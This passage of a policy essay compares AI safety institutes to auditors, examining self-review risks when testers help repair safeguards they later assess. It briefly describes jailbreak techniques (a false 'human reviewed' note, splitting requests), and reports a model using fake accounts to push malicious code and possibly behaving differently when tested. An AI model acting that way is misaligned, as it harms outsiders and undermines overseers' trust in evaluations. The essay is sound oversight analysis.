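| Retesting the repair | Varies: AISI gains from a pass if it suggested the repair | Varies: low if the developer designed the repair alone, high if AISI did | Low: measuring a repair is different from deciding on one | Low: the result may go against the developer |
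| Supplying attacks to measure progress | Some: high scores make the joint work look successful | High if AISI relies on the scores: they depend on its choice of attacks | Some: the attacks become targets for the developer's engineers | Low: the attacks make no case for the developer |
| Advising on evidence for a risk argument | Some: AISI will want an argument that followed its advice to hold up | High if AISI later reviews the argument: it would be judging its own standard of proof | Some: high if AISI decides how much evidence is enough for release | Low, unless AISI helps present the argument to officials |
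| Stating publicly that the safeguards improved | High: praise for the repairs is also praise for AISI's help | High: the opinion covers the results of AISI's own work | Low: the developer has already made its decisions | Some: the developer can use the opinion to promote its product |

The ratings for mutual or conflicting interest leave out AISI's interest in access, which affects every act to some extent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that this access depends on developers' goodwill. A private report of a weakness strains that goodwill little, because the developer wants to know about it, but a public statement that the repairs had failed would strain it much more.

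### Finding and reporting weaknesses

Red-teaming a safeguard is close to an auditor's ordinary testing of controls. At OpenAI, for example, AISI found configuration errors that let malicious content into or out of the system without triggering moderation. An auditor who finds that some payments bypass the approval system reports a similar fault.

A good report of an attack often makes the fix clear. Anthropic disclosed that government testers could get past an early classifier by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. Any engineer reading that would know that such notes must not change the classifier's output. Both the SEC and IESBA allow this overlap between testing and advice, since they let auditors recommend improvements to controls they have tested.

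But IESBA's exception covers advice that comes out of an audit, and it isn't clear that AISI was doing anything equivalent. OpenAI wrote that the work was meant to keep improving the safeguards and was not tied to any one launch. It seems too strict to class the testing itself as advisory work on that basis, since an attack exposes the same weakness whatever the testers plan to publish. The case for placing any suggestions AISI made about repairs outside the exception is harder to dismiss.

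### Designing a repair or a risk method

Advice becomes more like design as it becomes more detailed. IESBA's staff give the example of a company that needs to comply with a new law. An auditor can generally explain how to comply without creating a self-review threat, but detailed advice on designing the compliance process may create one if the audit could later cover that process.

Suppose AISI's testers get past a filter by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. They could tell the developer that the filter needs to check the whole conversation, and leave its engineers to work out how. Or they could tell the engineers to run a second classifier over the last 20 messages and block anything that scores above 0.7. If the engineers do that, AISI will have to judge its own choices of 20 messages and 0.7 when it retests the filter.

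The public record does not show which kind of advice AISI gave OpenAI. AISI later listed the work among its achievements, under the heading "We uncovered and helped fix critical vulnerabilities". "Helped fix" could mean that AISI's reports prompted the repairs, as an auditor's reports may, or that its staff helped design the repairs.

Anthropic's description is a little clearer. If its own engineers designed the new safeguard structure after testers found one universal jailbreak, the testers did only what an auditor could do. Their finding led to a much bigger change than an ordinary patch, but the size of the change hardly affects the classification, which depends on who made the decisions.

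Advice on risk methods raises the same problem less visibly. A developer may argue that its filter is good enough because breaking it takes an expert 50 hours and few malicious users would persist that long. If an institute decides for the developer how to measure that time and whether 50 hours is enough, and then reviews the argument, it is unlikely to object that the standard was too low.

AISI's general guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. AISI consulted developers on the principles and supplied a template. It then worked with outside researchers on an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's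 *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises the example, in which a hypothetical developer estimates how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards, then uses the results to model how far that effort would discourage real misuse.

Guidance for every developer is less of a problem than advice to one, because AISI gains little from any particular company's success with the template, and outsiders can read and criticise it. But if the model in the example overestimated how easily extra effort discourages attackers, AISI's own reviewers might be the least likely to notice. The advice Anthropic described was more specific to one company but still fairly modest. The institutes pointed out where the company might need more evidence, which resembles an auditor's comment on a weak control and is a much smaller role than writing the company's method for it.

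This kind of advice is becoming more important. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Two weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* announced plans to work with developers and others on best practice that could later feed into formal standards. AISI said it was not trying to impose requirements, but it could end up helping to write the standard, advising a company on how to meet it and then judging whether the company had done so.

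### How self-review could distort a safeguard test

A tester who returns to a repaired safeguard tends to start with the weaknesses already recorded. Suppose a filter has 40 weaknesses, and a team finds 12, which the developer repairs. If the other 28 are no harder to find, a second team with the same success rate but different ways of searching would find about eight of them. The first team, searching as before, might find only one or two, and could then report in good faith that the filter had become very hard to beat.

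The developer's own work can add to this effect. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks that AISI had found both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. A monitor tuned to a known set of attacks may do better against those attacks without doing better against new ones. OpenAI did not disclose whether it kept some of the attacks out of the tuning to allow a fair measurement.

The same effect could influence AISI's broader statistics. The 40-fold improvement in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is based on how long AISI's experts took to break each of two models. If the developer of the stronger model had already repaired its safeguards against those experts' attacks, the experts' times would increase more than other attackers' times would. But experts who know how a safeguard works should break it sooner, so the figure could be biased either way.

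A tester who helps repair a safeguard can also become invested in the repair. The SEC argued in 2000 that an auditor who had valued an important asset mid-year would be less likely to question that value at year-end. The ban on auditors recruiting managers for their clients rests on similar reasoning.

Institutes also have their own reasons to want repairs to succeed. AISI counts the repairs among its achievements, and NIST drew attention to the security improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic credited to CAISI's work. If the repaired safeguards later failed, that would cast doubt on those achievements.

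### The public verdict after joint repair

All of these distortions could affect an opinion like AISI's, published by OpenAI, that the safeguards "were substantially strengthened". AISI was assessing the safeguards after repairs that its own findings had guided. A favourable opinion also reflected well on both organisations, and OpenAI used it in a post about the security of its products.

The missing facts determine how serious the self-review was. If OpenAI designed every repair, AISI was roughly in the position of an auditor who reports a weak control and confirms the next year that the company has fixed it. If AISI helped choose the repairs, it was assessing its own work in the sense that the American rule prohibits. Readers also do not know whether AISI agreed the exact wording, or whether anyone uninvolved in the earlier rounds checked the conclusion.

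AISI's reported view was only that the safeguards had improved, which is easier to establish than that they were good enough. A tester can support a claim of improvement by showing that attacks that worked in May no longer worked in August. A claim that the safeguards were good enough requires some estimate of the attacks nobody has tried. Only OpenAI made that claim, in its conclusion about its monitoring.

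### Whether attacking a system protects against bias

The best reply to this argument is that red-teamers are not much like auditors, because breaking a safeguard gives them a result worth publishing, whereas an auditor who finds an error can expect a dispute with the client. Consistent with this, AISI worked closely with OpenAI in 2025 and still broke GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards the next year, although these were different safeguards from the ones it had helped strengthen.

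The SEC heard a weaker version of this argument in 2000, when academics pointed out that auditors also have reputations to protect. It accepted that such incentives existed but replied that audits still failed. Red-teamers have a stronger incentive because finding faults is their main job. But that incentive may weaken towards the end of a long joint project, when both sides have begun to judge success by how hard the system is to break.

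Other people can also check a successful attack by entering the tester's prompts and seeing whether the model gives the forbidden answer or refuses. Scoring borderline answers takes some judgement, but far less than an auditor needs to value a warehouse or predict whether a company will survive. In biology, few outsiders can check an attack because publishing a working one would be dangerous, but the developer's engineers can always try it themselves.

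This protects reports of weaknesses much better than favourable reports, because nobody can rerun an attack that the testers never thought of. An institute that reports finding no weaknesses can publish its hours and methods so that readers can judge its effort, but they still have to trust that the testers looked in the right places.

Third, repeated work finds deeper flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote that long collaborations achieve more than single tests. Both had an interest in praising the collaborations, but the details support the claim. CAISI had to keep working on the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent before it learned that attackers could exploit them. At Anthropic, government testers built an automated system that turned a fairly weak jailbreak into a universal one by refining it repeatedly. A team with only a week might have missed both results.

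Deep access also makes a favourable result more informative. If testers who could read the monitors' reasoning and ran no risk of a ban needed sophisticated techniques to get past the safeguards, most real attackers would have found it harder still. OpenAI also had other outside testers, who may have caught some of what AISI missed, and it reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns.

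There are good reasons to give testers deep access over a long period and to believe them when they report that a safeguard fails, but none of these reasons requires the testers to help design repairs. CAISI could have found the same flaws, and AISI could have read the same monitors' reasoning, while leaving every decision about repairs to OpenAI. The accounting firms' argument that consulting makes them better auditors has the same gap.

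### Classifying a new piece of advisory work

An institute, or an outsider with enough information, could classify any new piece of work as follows:

1. Identify the safeguard or risk argument that the work concerns, and any assessment of it that the institute has given or might give to outsiders. If there is none, self-review does not arise, but a later request for an assessment reopens the question.
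2. Ask whether the work could change that safeguard or argument. Even a small change counts.
3. Ask whether the assessors might have to evaluate or rely on a judgement that the institute made during the work, such as its choice of repair, threshold or test attacks. If the answer here or at step 2 is no, go to step 5.
4. Find out who made the decisions. The work is a permitted recommendation if it came out of testing and the developer was free to refuse it, chose the repair and worked out the details. Otherwise it is design, the counterpart of a barred service.
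5. Check the remaining principles. The institute should not gain from the repair's success, take decisions that belong to the developer or lend its name to the developer's case.
6. Add the work to everything else the institute has done for that developer. IESBA requires audit firms to consider the combined effect of their services, and a dozen modest suggestions about one filter may amount to a design.

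For AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI, the answer to step 2 is yes, and the answer to step 3 is probably yes. Step 4 remains open until AISI or OpenAI discloses who chose the repairs.

The name of an arrangement should not affect whether the work counts as designing a safeguard. IESBA's staff warn audit firms against disguising a service, for example by naming another organisation as the client. If institute staff set the alarm threshold for a developer's monitor, they have designed part of a safeguard, even if the agreement calls the work a research partnership. Sending the developer a list of successful attacks is only reporting weaknesses, even under a consulting agreement.

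## Where the comparison with auditors fails

These steps are based on rules written for private firms that are paid by the companies they audit. A government institute has different funders, duties and powers. Some of these differences weaken the case for treating its advice as a prohibited service, while others expose it to pressures that the audit rules barely address.

### Money, opinions and the public interest

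Developers do not pay AISI or CAISI to test their models. A developer therefore cannot punish a harsh finding by cutting a fee, and no tester's income depends on one client the way David Duncan's depended on Enron. OpenAI's contribution to AISI's grant programme complicates this slightly, but the self-interest that led to the American ban is much weaker for the institutes. Self-review is just as much of a problem for them as for auditors, because it does not depend on payment.

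The institutes also do not issue anything like an auditor's standard opinion, and their reports do not certify that a model is safe. AISI thought the science was too young for certification, and wrote in the same 2024 account that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. The depth of its tests also varies, because it planned to start with automated tests, which take a week or two including the report, and to go on to several weeks of expert work only if earlier results caused concern.

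An institute with no set form of report has more ways to be tactful than an auditor does. An auditor that objects to a company's accounts must qualify its opinion or withhold it, and investors notice either. An institute can describe a weakness without naming the model, study a different question or publish nothing. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the testers found no problem, never looked for one or decided to keep quiet. In this respect an institute probably needs stronger independence measures than an auditor does, although looser rules seem reasonable in another respect, since a biased report does less damage if its claims are more limited.

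The institutes' public purpose is a better argument for leniency. A company can usually buy consulting from a firm that does not audit it, so the American ban does investors little harm. An institute's advice may stop someone from using a model to build a weapon, and giving that advice is part of its job. The Cabinet Office said in September 2026 that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, to make models safer" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

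That is a good reason to let institutes help developers, but it does not make their assessment of the result more reliable. Testers who believe their work protects the public may be more attached to a fix they helped make than consultants who did it for the money.

An institute also writes for different readers than an auditor does. AISI exists mainly to inform governments, and a British minister can ask its testers what they did and what worried them. A hospital has only the published report, so undisclosed advisory work is more likely to mislead the hospital than the minister.

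### Who else could do the work

A company whose audit firm has to step down can hire one of a few others, but there are even fewer government testers to choose from. AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise that others lack, and that working out how someone might misuse a model often requires sensitive information about the people who might try. If AISI had to stop assessing Anthropic's classifiers because it had advised on them, the obvious replacement would be the US institute, which had also worked on them. Applying the audit rule strictly could leave nobody with the right clearance to do the assessment.

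This argument is weaker for work that needs no secret information. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe growing competition for AISI from other public bodies and American non-profits, as well as a cluster of British testing firms. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as its employees. Other organisations can therefore do some of the helping or assessing. But METR has this access because Anthropic agreed to it, so handing work to private evaluators would not end the assessor's dependence on the company it assesses.

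### Access by permission

Britain's Companies Act 2006 gives an auditor the right to see a company's books at any time and to demand explanations from its staff. An American listed company that refused its auditor access could not file the audited accounts the SEC requires. But AISI has no power to make a developer hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it that power would require legislation.

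AISI could still test a model after release, much as a customer could, and it needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. But it would lose the chance to find weaknesses before the public could use the model. It would also lose the special access, such as reading the monitors' reasoning, that made its 2025 work with OpenAI productive.

In September 2026 AISI lost some of its early access, mostly because of decisions in Washington. The US government had spent the summer taking control of who could use new models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), President Trump signed an order in June creating a voluntary review of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The same month Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI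 limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, though it said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models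 with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before the report.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day, Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reported that Narayan had said AISI would keep its early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned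 after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had been withholding Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when the first report appeared.

Anthropic may have had a motive to retaliate. On 4 August, four weeks before the launch of Mythos 5.1, AISI disclosed the unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 took in its hacking test. These actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

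American policy is a much better explanation. The White House made the same request to OpenAI, and in October Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident alongside AISI's. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which doesn't quite fit this explanation. Perhaps American testers had already finished with Astra, or Anthropic was more cautious after the June directive.

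If the US government caused AISI to lose access, AISI could not have kept it by writing kinder reports about either company. AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the developers. Audit rules deal with ties between an auditor and its client, so they offer no remedy for dependence on a foreign government. Even a British law entitling AISI to new models might not have helped much while the US government was asking the companies to wait.

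### Staff who move between institutes and developers

The audit rules cover staff who leave to work for a client, but their penalty fits institutes badly. If a senior auditor becomes a client's finance chief too soon after working on its audit, the firm can no longer audit that client. If AISI had to stop assessing OpenAI whenever one of AISI's senior testers took a job there, OpenAI could end the assessments by hiring one of them.

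Some senior staff have come to the institutes from developers. Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI, where he became chief scientist. Staffing an institute any other way would be hard, since until recently few people outside the companies had worked on the most advanced models.

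Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. The lower pay also gives testers a reason to leave. A tester who hopes for a developer's offer may not want to embarrass that developer in public. But developers hire red-teamers for their skill at breaking things, so a private report that exposes serious flaws could help a tester get hired. The hope of a job is therefore more likely to soften what testers publish than to make them test less aggressively.

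Irving has criticised the companies publicly since leaving AISI. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that their security was too weak to stop a hostile state from taking their models, as Butcher reported. But he was no longer speaking for AISI, and his criticism was about protection against theft, not safeguards that AISI had assessed. A few careers are also too small a sample to show how many testers leave for developers, or whether those testers' last reports were gentler than their earlier ones.

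### Control by the institute's own government

The US institute is less exposed to pressure from developers than auditors are to pressure from their clients, because a developer that has seen the government force a rival's models offline has good reason to cooperate with government testers. But the institute is more exposed to pressure from politicians, since it has little protection from that same government.

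On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former government officials (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISSI also had no permanent head. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, his successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, was filling in.

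CAISI had also stopped publishing its research. It released the assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with AISI in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why its AI safety reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the institute.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the institute's decisions, and that someone might alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others replied that working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Even a fully independent institute will miss weaknesses if it cannot afford enough testers.

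The reply has some force, but money and prominence would only improve the institute's tests, not help outsiders judge whether to believe the results. Outsiders cannot judge that at all while the institute publishes nothing. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but with nothing public to compare, nobody outside government could easily tell if it had.

OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. A developer that helps secure its assessor's budget earns some gratitude, even if it pays the assessor nothing. But OpenAI may equally have made the request because it finds the tests useful, and such support is a much weaker tie than a fee.

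Washington's secrecy made the September episode worse for everyone else. In August the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document or the measures it would use, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). British observers feared that reviews of advanced models would become the "sole province of Washington" (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). If that had happened, a hospital or a smaller country would have had to rely on tests with undisclosed rules and unpublished results.

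The American rules for auditors of listed companies do not deal with this problem, because those auditors do not work for the government. GAO's standards for public auditors come closer, because they count both outside pressure on the audit organisation and its position within the government as threats to independence.

AISI is also exposed to pressure from its own government. It is a directorate of DSIT, the ministry that plans to use Google DeepMind's products, and in October it needed a minister, Narayan, to win back its access. But Narayan does not seem to have stayed silent in return. The minister was due to warn developers the next day that they must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves.

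### Critics and defenders of close cooperation

Araujo and colleagues discuss the risk that the institutes' ties to industry will lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. They accept that the institutes could not test models before release without working closely with developers. But they report a worry that working this closely creates bad incentives for oversight, especially when the relationship depends on voluntary commitments that the companies came up with themselves.

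They also report a worry that voluntary cooperation may make governments less willing to regulate. This could happen even if every assessment were accurate, and separating advice from assessment would not prevent it. A minister might see developers opening their systems to AISI, conclude that the companies were behaving responsibly, and drop a bill that would have bound them.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes prioritize transparency and leave regulation to other agencies. A developer may share more with testers who cannot fine it, but testers who cannot compel it to do anything depend on its cooperation. Araujo and colleagues also see advantages in a single agency with both the expertise and the power to regulate, and do not settle which arrangement is better.

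AI Now, a research institute often critical of the AI industry, went further in February 2025, when AISI took its present name and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear AI systems for use before they were ready, and said that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

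AISI's record since then does not look superficial, but Khlaaf's point about insulation does not depend on how many faults AISI finds. Complete insulation, however, would end most testing before release unless AISI also gained a legal right to access the models. Khlaaf was mainly discussing military and national security uses, where wrongly declaring a model safe could do serious harm and the case for giving up that testing is strongest.

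Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI's work with developers is highly effective and that its tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. These benefits are concrete, while the harm from closeness is so far mostly suspected. They also think AISI can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But they want it to rely less on early access, do more research on international AI safety and help British testing firms grow. This would leave it with more to do if a developer stopped cooperating.

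### Whether access can replace fees as a source of bias

Access can bias an assessor much as a fee can, because the company under assessment can withdraw something the assessor needs. A large accounting firm that loses one client still has hundreds. But only a handful of developers build the most advanced models, so AISI would lose much of its purpose if one of them stopped cooperating.

A developer can also reduce access quietly, much as a company's managers can cut their auditor's consulting work. It could give AISI one week with a model instead of three, or stop letting its testers read the monitors' reasoning. The Financial Times noticed within about a week that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 at all, but a shorter test would probably have gone unnoticed.

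Access gives a developer less influence over testers than money would for other reasons too. Testers do not personally profit from access. A developer that refuses it loses AISI's free help in finding flaws and invites awkward questions or even legislation. Although a developer can decline a test, it has far fewer assessors to choose from than Gujarat's factories had.

Dependence on access to models can replace fees as a source of bias, though it probably affects managers more than testers. A red-teamer trying to break a filter is unlikely to be thinking about next year's access agreement, but the person who negotiates that agreement may also help decide what AISI publishes, when, and whether it names the model.

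There is no public evidence that this has happened at AISI, and some evidence against it. AISI published its finding about Astra's supply-chain attacks on 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force. It published its analysis of Mythos 5 less than two weeks after its access was reportedly restored. In the exchange over that analysis, according to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. An institute afraid of losing access would have avoided that argument.

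These examples are not conclusive. AISI could hardly have kept quiet about the Mythos 5 test, because the model's actions had affected outsiders and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it did in all its hacking tests at the time. It also had less access to lose in late September. And published criticism cannot rule out that AISI withheld other criticism.

AISI's private reports would be the most direct evidence. If they described serious weaknesses that its public reports left out, and the omissions mostly occurred around the time of negotiations over access, AISI's dependence on developers would be a likely explanation, except where publication would have helped attackers. A log of when each developer granted access, and how much, would show how developers respond to criticism. If access shrank after critical reports, and only from the developer AISI had criticised, that developer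 would evidently be using access to pressure AISI, though this alone would not prove that AISI gave way.

Researchers could also compare models that AISI tests by permission with models that anyone can download. Suppose AISI reported serious weaknesses in eight of ten downloadable models but in only three of ten that it tested by permission. It might be lenient toward developers whose permission it needs, or those developers might have better safeguards. To find out, a second team with the same access, but no need to be invited back, would have to repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If that team also found serious weaknesses in about three of the ten, there would be much less reason to worry that AISI's need for access makes it lenient.

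## How other bodies that advise and assess draw the line

Public bodies combined advice with assessment long before the AI institutes existed. Some rules limit what an assessor may do for the organisation it assesses. Others let one public programme do both jobs but keep the advisers and assessors apart.

### Government auditors

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, come closest to the institutes' situation because they cover a public agency that checks contractors on behalf of a government department. They require the agency to be independent of the contractors. By the same reasoning, AISI could work for ministers as closely as it liked but would have to be independent of OpenAI. The current version applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2025 and mainly changes how audit bodies manage the quality of their work, according to GAO's *Government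 Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024).

Before agreeing to help a body it audits, an auditor must decide whether the help would threaten its independence, either alone or combined with other help. Routine advice during an audit, such as answering questions or passing on best practice, is exempt if it takes little time and does not become a project with its own formal report. Months of weekly meetings about repairs would be harder to call routine. Writing standards or methods for general use doesn't usually threaten independence, so AISI's published template for safeguard evaluation would probably be acceptable.

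An auditor always loses its independence if it takes over management's responsibilities. GAO says these include deciding which recommendations to carry out and accepting responsibility for designing internal controls. It also gives the example of an auditor who writes management's plan for correcting the faults the audit found. An institute that found 12 weaknesses in a filter and then wrote the developer's plan for fixing them would be doing much the same thing.

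Other help is allowed if the audited body stays in charge of it. Management must appoint someone with enough skill to oversee the work, judge the results and accept responsibility for them. This person doesn't have to be able to do the work but should be able to recognise a serious error in it. If the body has nobody suitable, the help impairs the auditor's independence. OpenAI's engineers would easily meet this condition. A small developer with no safeguards team might not, so help is most likely to compromise the assessor when it goes to the developers that need it most.

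If the help still creates a threat, the auditor can keep the people who gave it off the audit team, ask an uninvolved auditor to review the work, or have another audit organisation evaluate the results. Moving the audit to another office of the same organisation does not remove the threat, although using different people may reduce it. The threat can also continue after the help ends. If an auditor designs an accounting system that will run for many years, outsiders may doubt the auditor's work for as long as the system is in use.

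The auditor must record any threat to its independence that required action, and the action it took. It must also record whether management was able to oversee the help, and what the two sides agreed about its purpose and limits. A poor record does not in itself impair independence, but without a good one an outsider has little way of checking the auditor's decision.

If a statute requires a government auditor both to give help that threatens its independence and to do the audit, the auditor must disclose the threat and qualify its statement that the audit met the standards. An institute whose remit comes from a ministry would not strictly fit this exception, because a ministry can change a remit without a new law. If an auditor discovers a threat after publishing and concludes that the report would have been different without it, the auditor must warn known users, take the report off its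 website and post a notice of the removal.

These standards did not prevent serious failures at the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which audits the Pentagon's contractors and gives accounting and financial advice on their contracts. GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2009) examined 69 of the agency's audits and related assignments and found serious deficiencies in 65. GAO judged that the auditors' independence was compromised in seven of the sample's 37 audits of contractors' internal controls. Some auditors had provided substantial non-audit services to a contractor they later audited. Others had failed to get full access to records, or had held back a report so that the contractor could fix the problems first.

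One auditor told GAO that he had skipped detailed tests of a contractor's billing system because "the contractor would not appreciate it." The agency gave that contractor seven months to deal with six significant deficiencies, then dropped two of them and downgraded the other four. All 37 reports stated that the audits had followed government standards. The agency eventually withdrew 80 reports, most because of an earlier GAO investigation.

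GAO mainly blamed a management culture that valued the number of audits over their quality. Its figures do not describe the whole agency, because it deliberately chose offices that gave mostly favourable opinions. Still, these auditors deferred to contractors who were not paying them. The fact that an institute takes no fees is therefore weaker evidence of its independence than it may appear, and so is its own statement that it follows a standard.

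### Workplace safety consultants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and penalises employers who break safety rules. It also funds a free, confidential consultation programme, mainly for small businesses. State employees visit a workplace at the employer's request, identify hazards and suggest ways to correct them, but cannot issue citations or fines.

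OSHA's *Relationship to enforcement*, a section of 29 CFR Part 1908, requires states to run consultation independently of enforcement and under its own managers. In states that run their own inspections, these managers must be separate from those who manage and schedule the inspections. Consultants may not give OSHA an employer's name or the file from a visit for use in enforcement, except in a few cases, most importantly when the employer fails to remove an imminent danger or correct a serious hazard.

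An employer who corrects a serious hazard on time is not referred to inspectors for it. According to the Missouri Department of Labor's *Hazards*, an employer who applies for a visit promises to correct every serious hazard the consultant identifies. If the employer later refuses, the consultant must tell the programme's manager, who explains the consequences, including the manager's duty to refer the company to inspectors. The State of Oklahoma's *Request an OSHA Consultation* promises that consultants will not report possible violations to enforcement staff, but this holds only as long as the employer corrects serious hazards.

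The consultant's advice does not bind a later inspector, who can cite a hazard the consultant missed. The employer cannot use the consultant's mistake as a defence. The employer does not have to mention the visit or, in most cases, hand over the consultant's report. OSHA may obtain the report if it independently finds reason to believe that the employer left a serious hazard uncorrected, created it again or lied to the programme. This protects strongly against self-review, because the inspector did not give the advice and usually has not read it.

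The protection is weaker for employers who earn an exemption from routine inspections. To qualify, an employer must have a consultant examine the whole workplace, correct every hazard found and begin a full safety programme. OSHA then takes the workplace off its schedule of planned inspections for at least a year, so the consultant's visit effectively replaces them for that period. Inspectors still respond to deaths, imminent dangers and formal complaints, but a hazard the consultant overlooked may go unnoticed until one of those occurs.

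The programme finds many hazards but has been lax about referring employers who do not correct them. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Consultation Program Does Not Ensure Worker Safety* (2007) examined three states over three years, in which the programme had identified and corrected 28,169 serious hazards. It found that officials seldom referred employers who missed their deadlines, and that they granted extensions without making sure that workers were protected in the meantime. OSHA replied that employers had corrected most serious hazards on time, and that the second problem was missing paperwork. The inspector general answered that the remaining hazards put workers at risk, and that without the paperwork OSHA could not be sure that workers had been protected.

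OSHA's own performance measure hid some of the delay. It counted a correction as timely if the employer made it within 14 days of the latest deadline, including any extensions, so officials could make a late correction count as timely by granting more time.

In 1978, GAO had found a similar reluctance to refer employers, when state officials told it that the threat of referral discouraged requests for help. An institute that depends on voluntary access has a similar reason to be lenient. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2001) found that employers used the programme mainly to make their workplaces safer and to prepare for inspections, and that OSHA lacked the data to separate the programme's results from those of its other work. The 28,169 corrections are therefore good evidence that the consultants were useful, but they do not show how many injuries the programme prevented.

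### Certifiers and inspection bodies

Private certifiers follow a stricter rule on advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the international standard for organisations that certify management systems, such as a company's procedures for information security. Its 2015 edition bars a certifier from offering management system consultancy to anyone, even companies it does not certify. Consultancy means taking part in setting up or running a system, for example by writing its procedures or giving specific advice on how to build it. A certifier may still explain what a requirement means or share general information about good practice.

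Certifiers' auditors may point out opportunities for improvement, but when they find that a company has failed to meet a requirement, they must not suggest the cause or the solution. This is much stricter than the SEC and GAO rules, which both allow auditors to recommend fixes. Under the certifiers' rule, AISI could tell a developer that a false note about human review had fooled its classifier, but not how to fix the classifier.

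The standard also covers less direct ties. A person who has advised a company should not help certify it until two years after the advice ended. The certifier itself should wait just as long if the advice came from an organisation with which it has a relationship. These restrictions deal with self-review, but companies still choose and pay their certifiers, as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their pollution auditors.

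ISO/IEC 17020 covers bodies that inspect things such as lifts, pressure vessels and electrical installations. The 2012 edition does not require all of them to be equally independent, but sorts them into three types:

- Type A bodies have no part in designing, making, supplying, using or maintaining the items they inspect.
- Type B bodies are a separate part of a larger organisation and inspect only for that organisation.
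- Type C bodies may design or make the kind of item they inspect and may also inspect for outside customers, but they must separate the two responsibilities internally. The same person may not normally design and inspect the same item.

An institute that designed a filter and had different employees test it would resemble a Type C body. Only customers who know the standard can tell from this label how independent the inspector is.

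### Article 31 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the certifiers' approach to AI. Some high-risk AI systems need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check them. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the companies whose systems they assess and of those companies' competitors. The bodies, their senior managers and their assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity that could conflict with their independent judgement, consultancy in particular. Their staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the authorities that supervise them.

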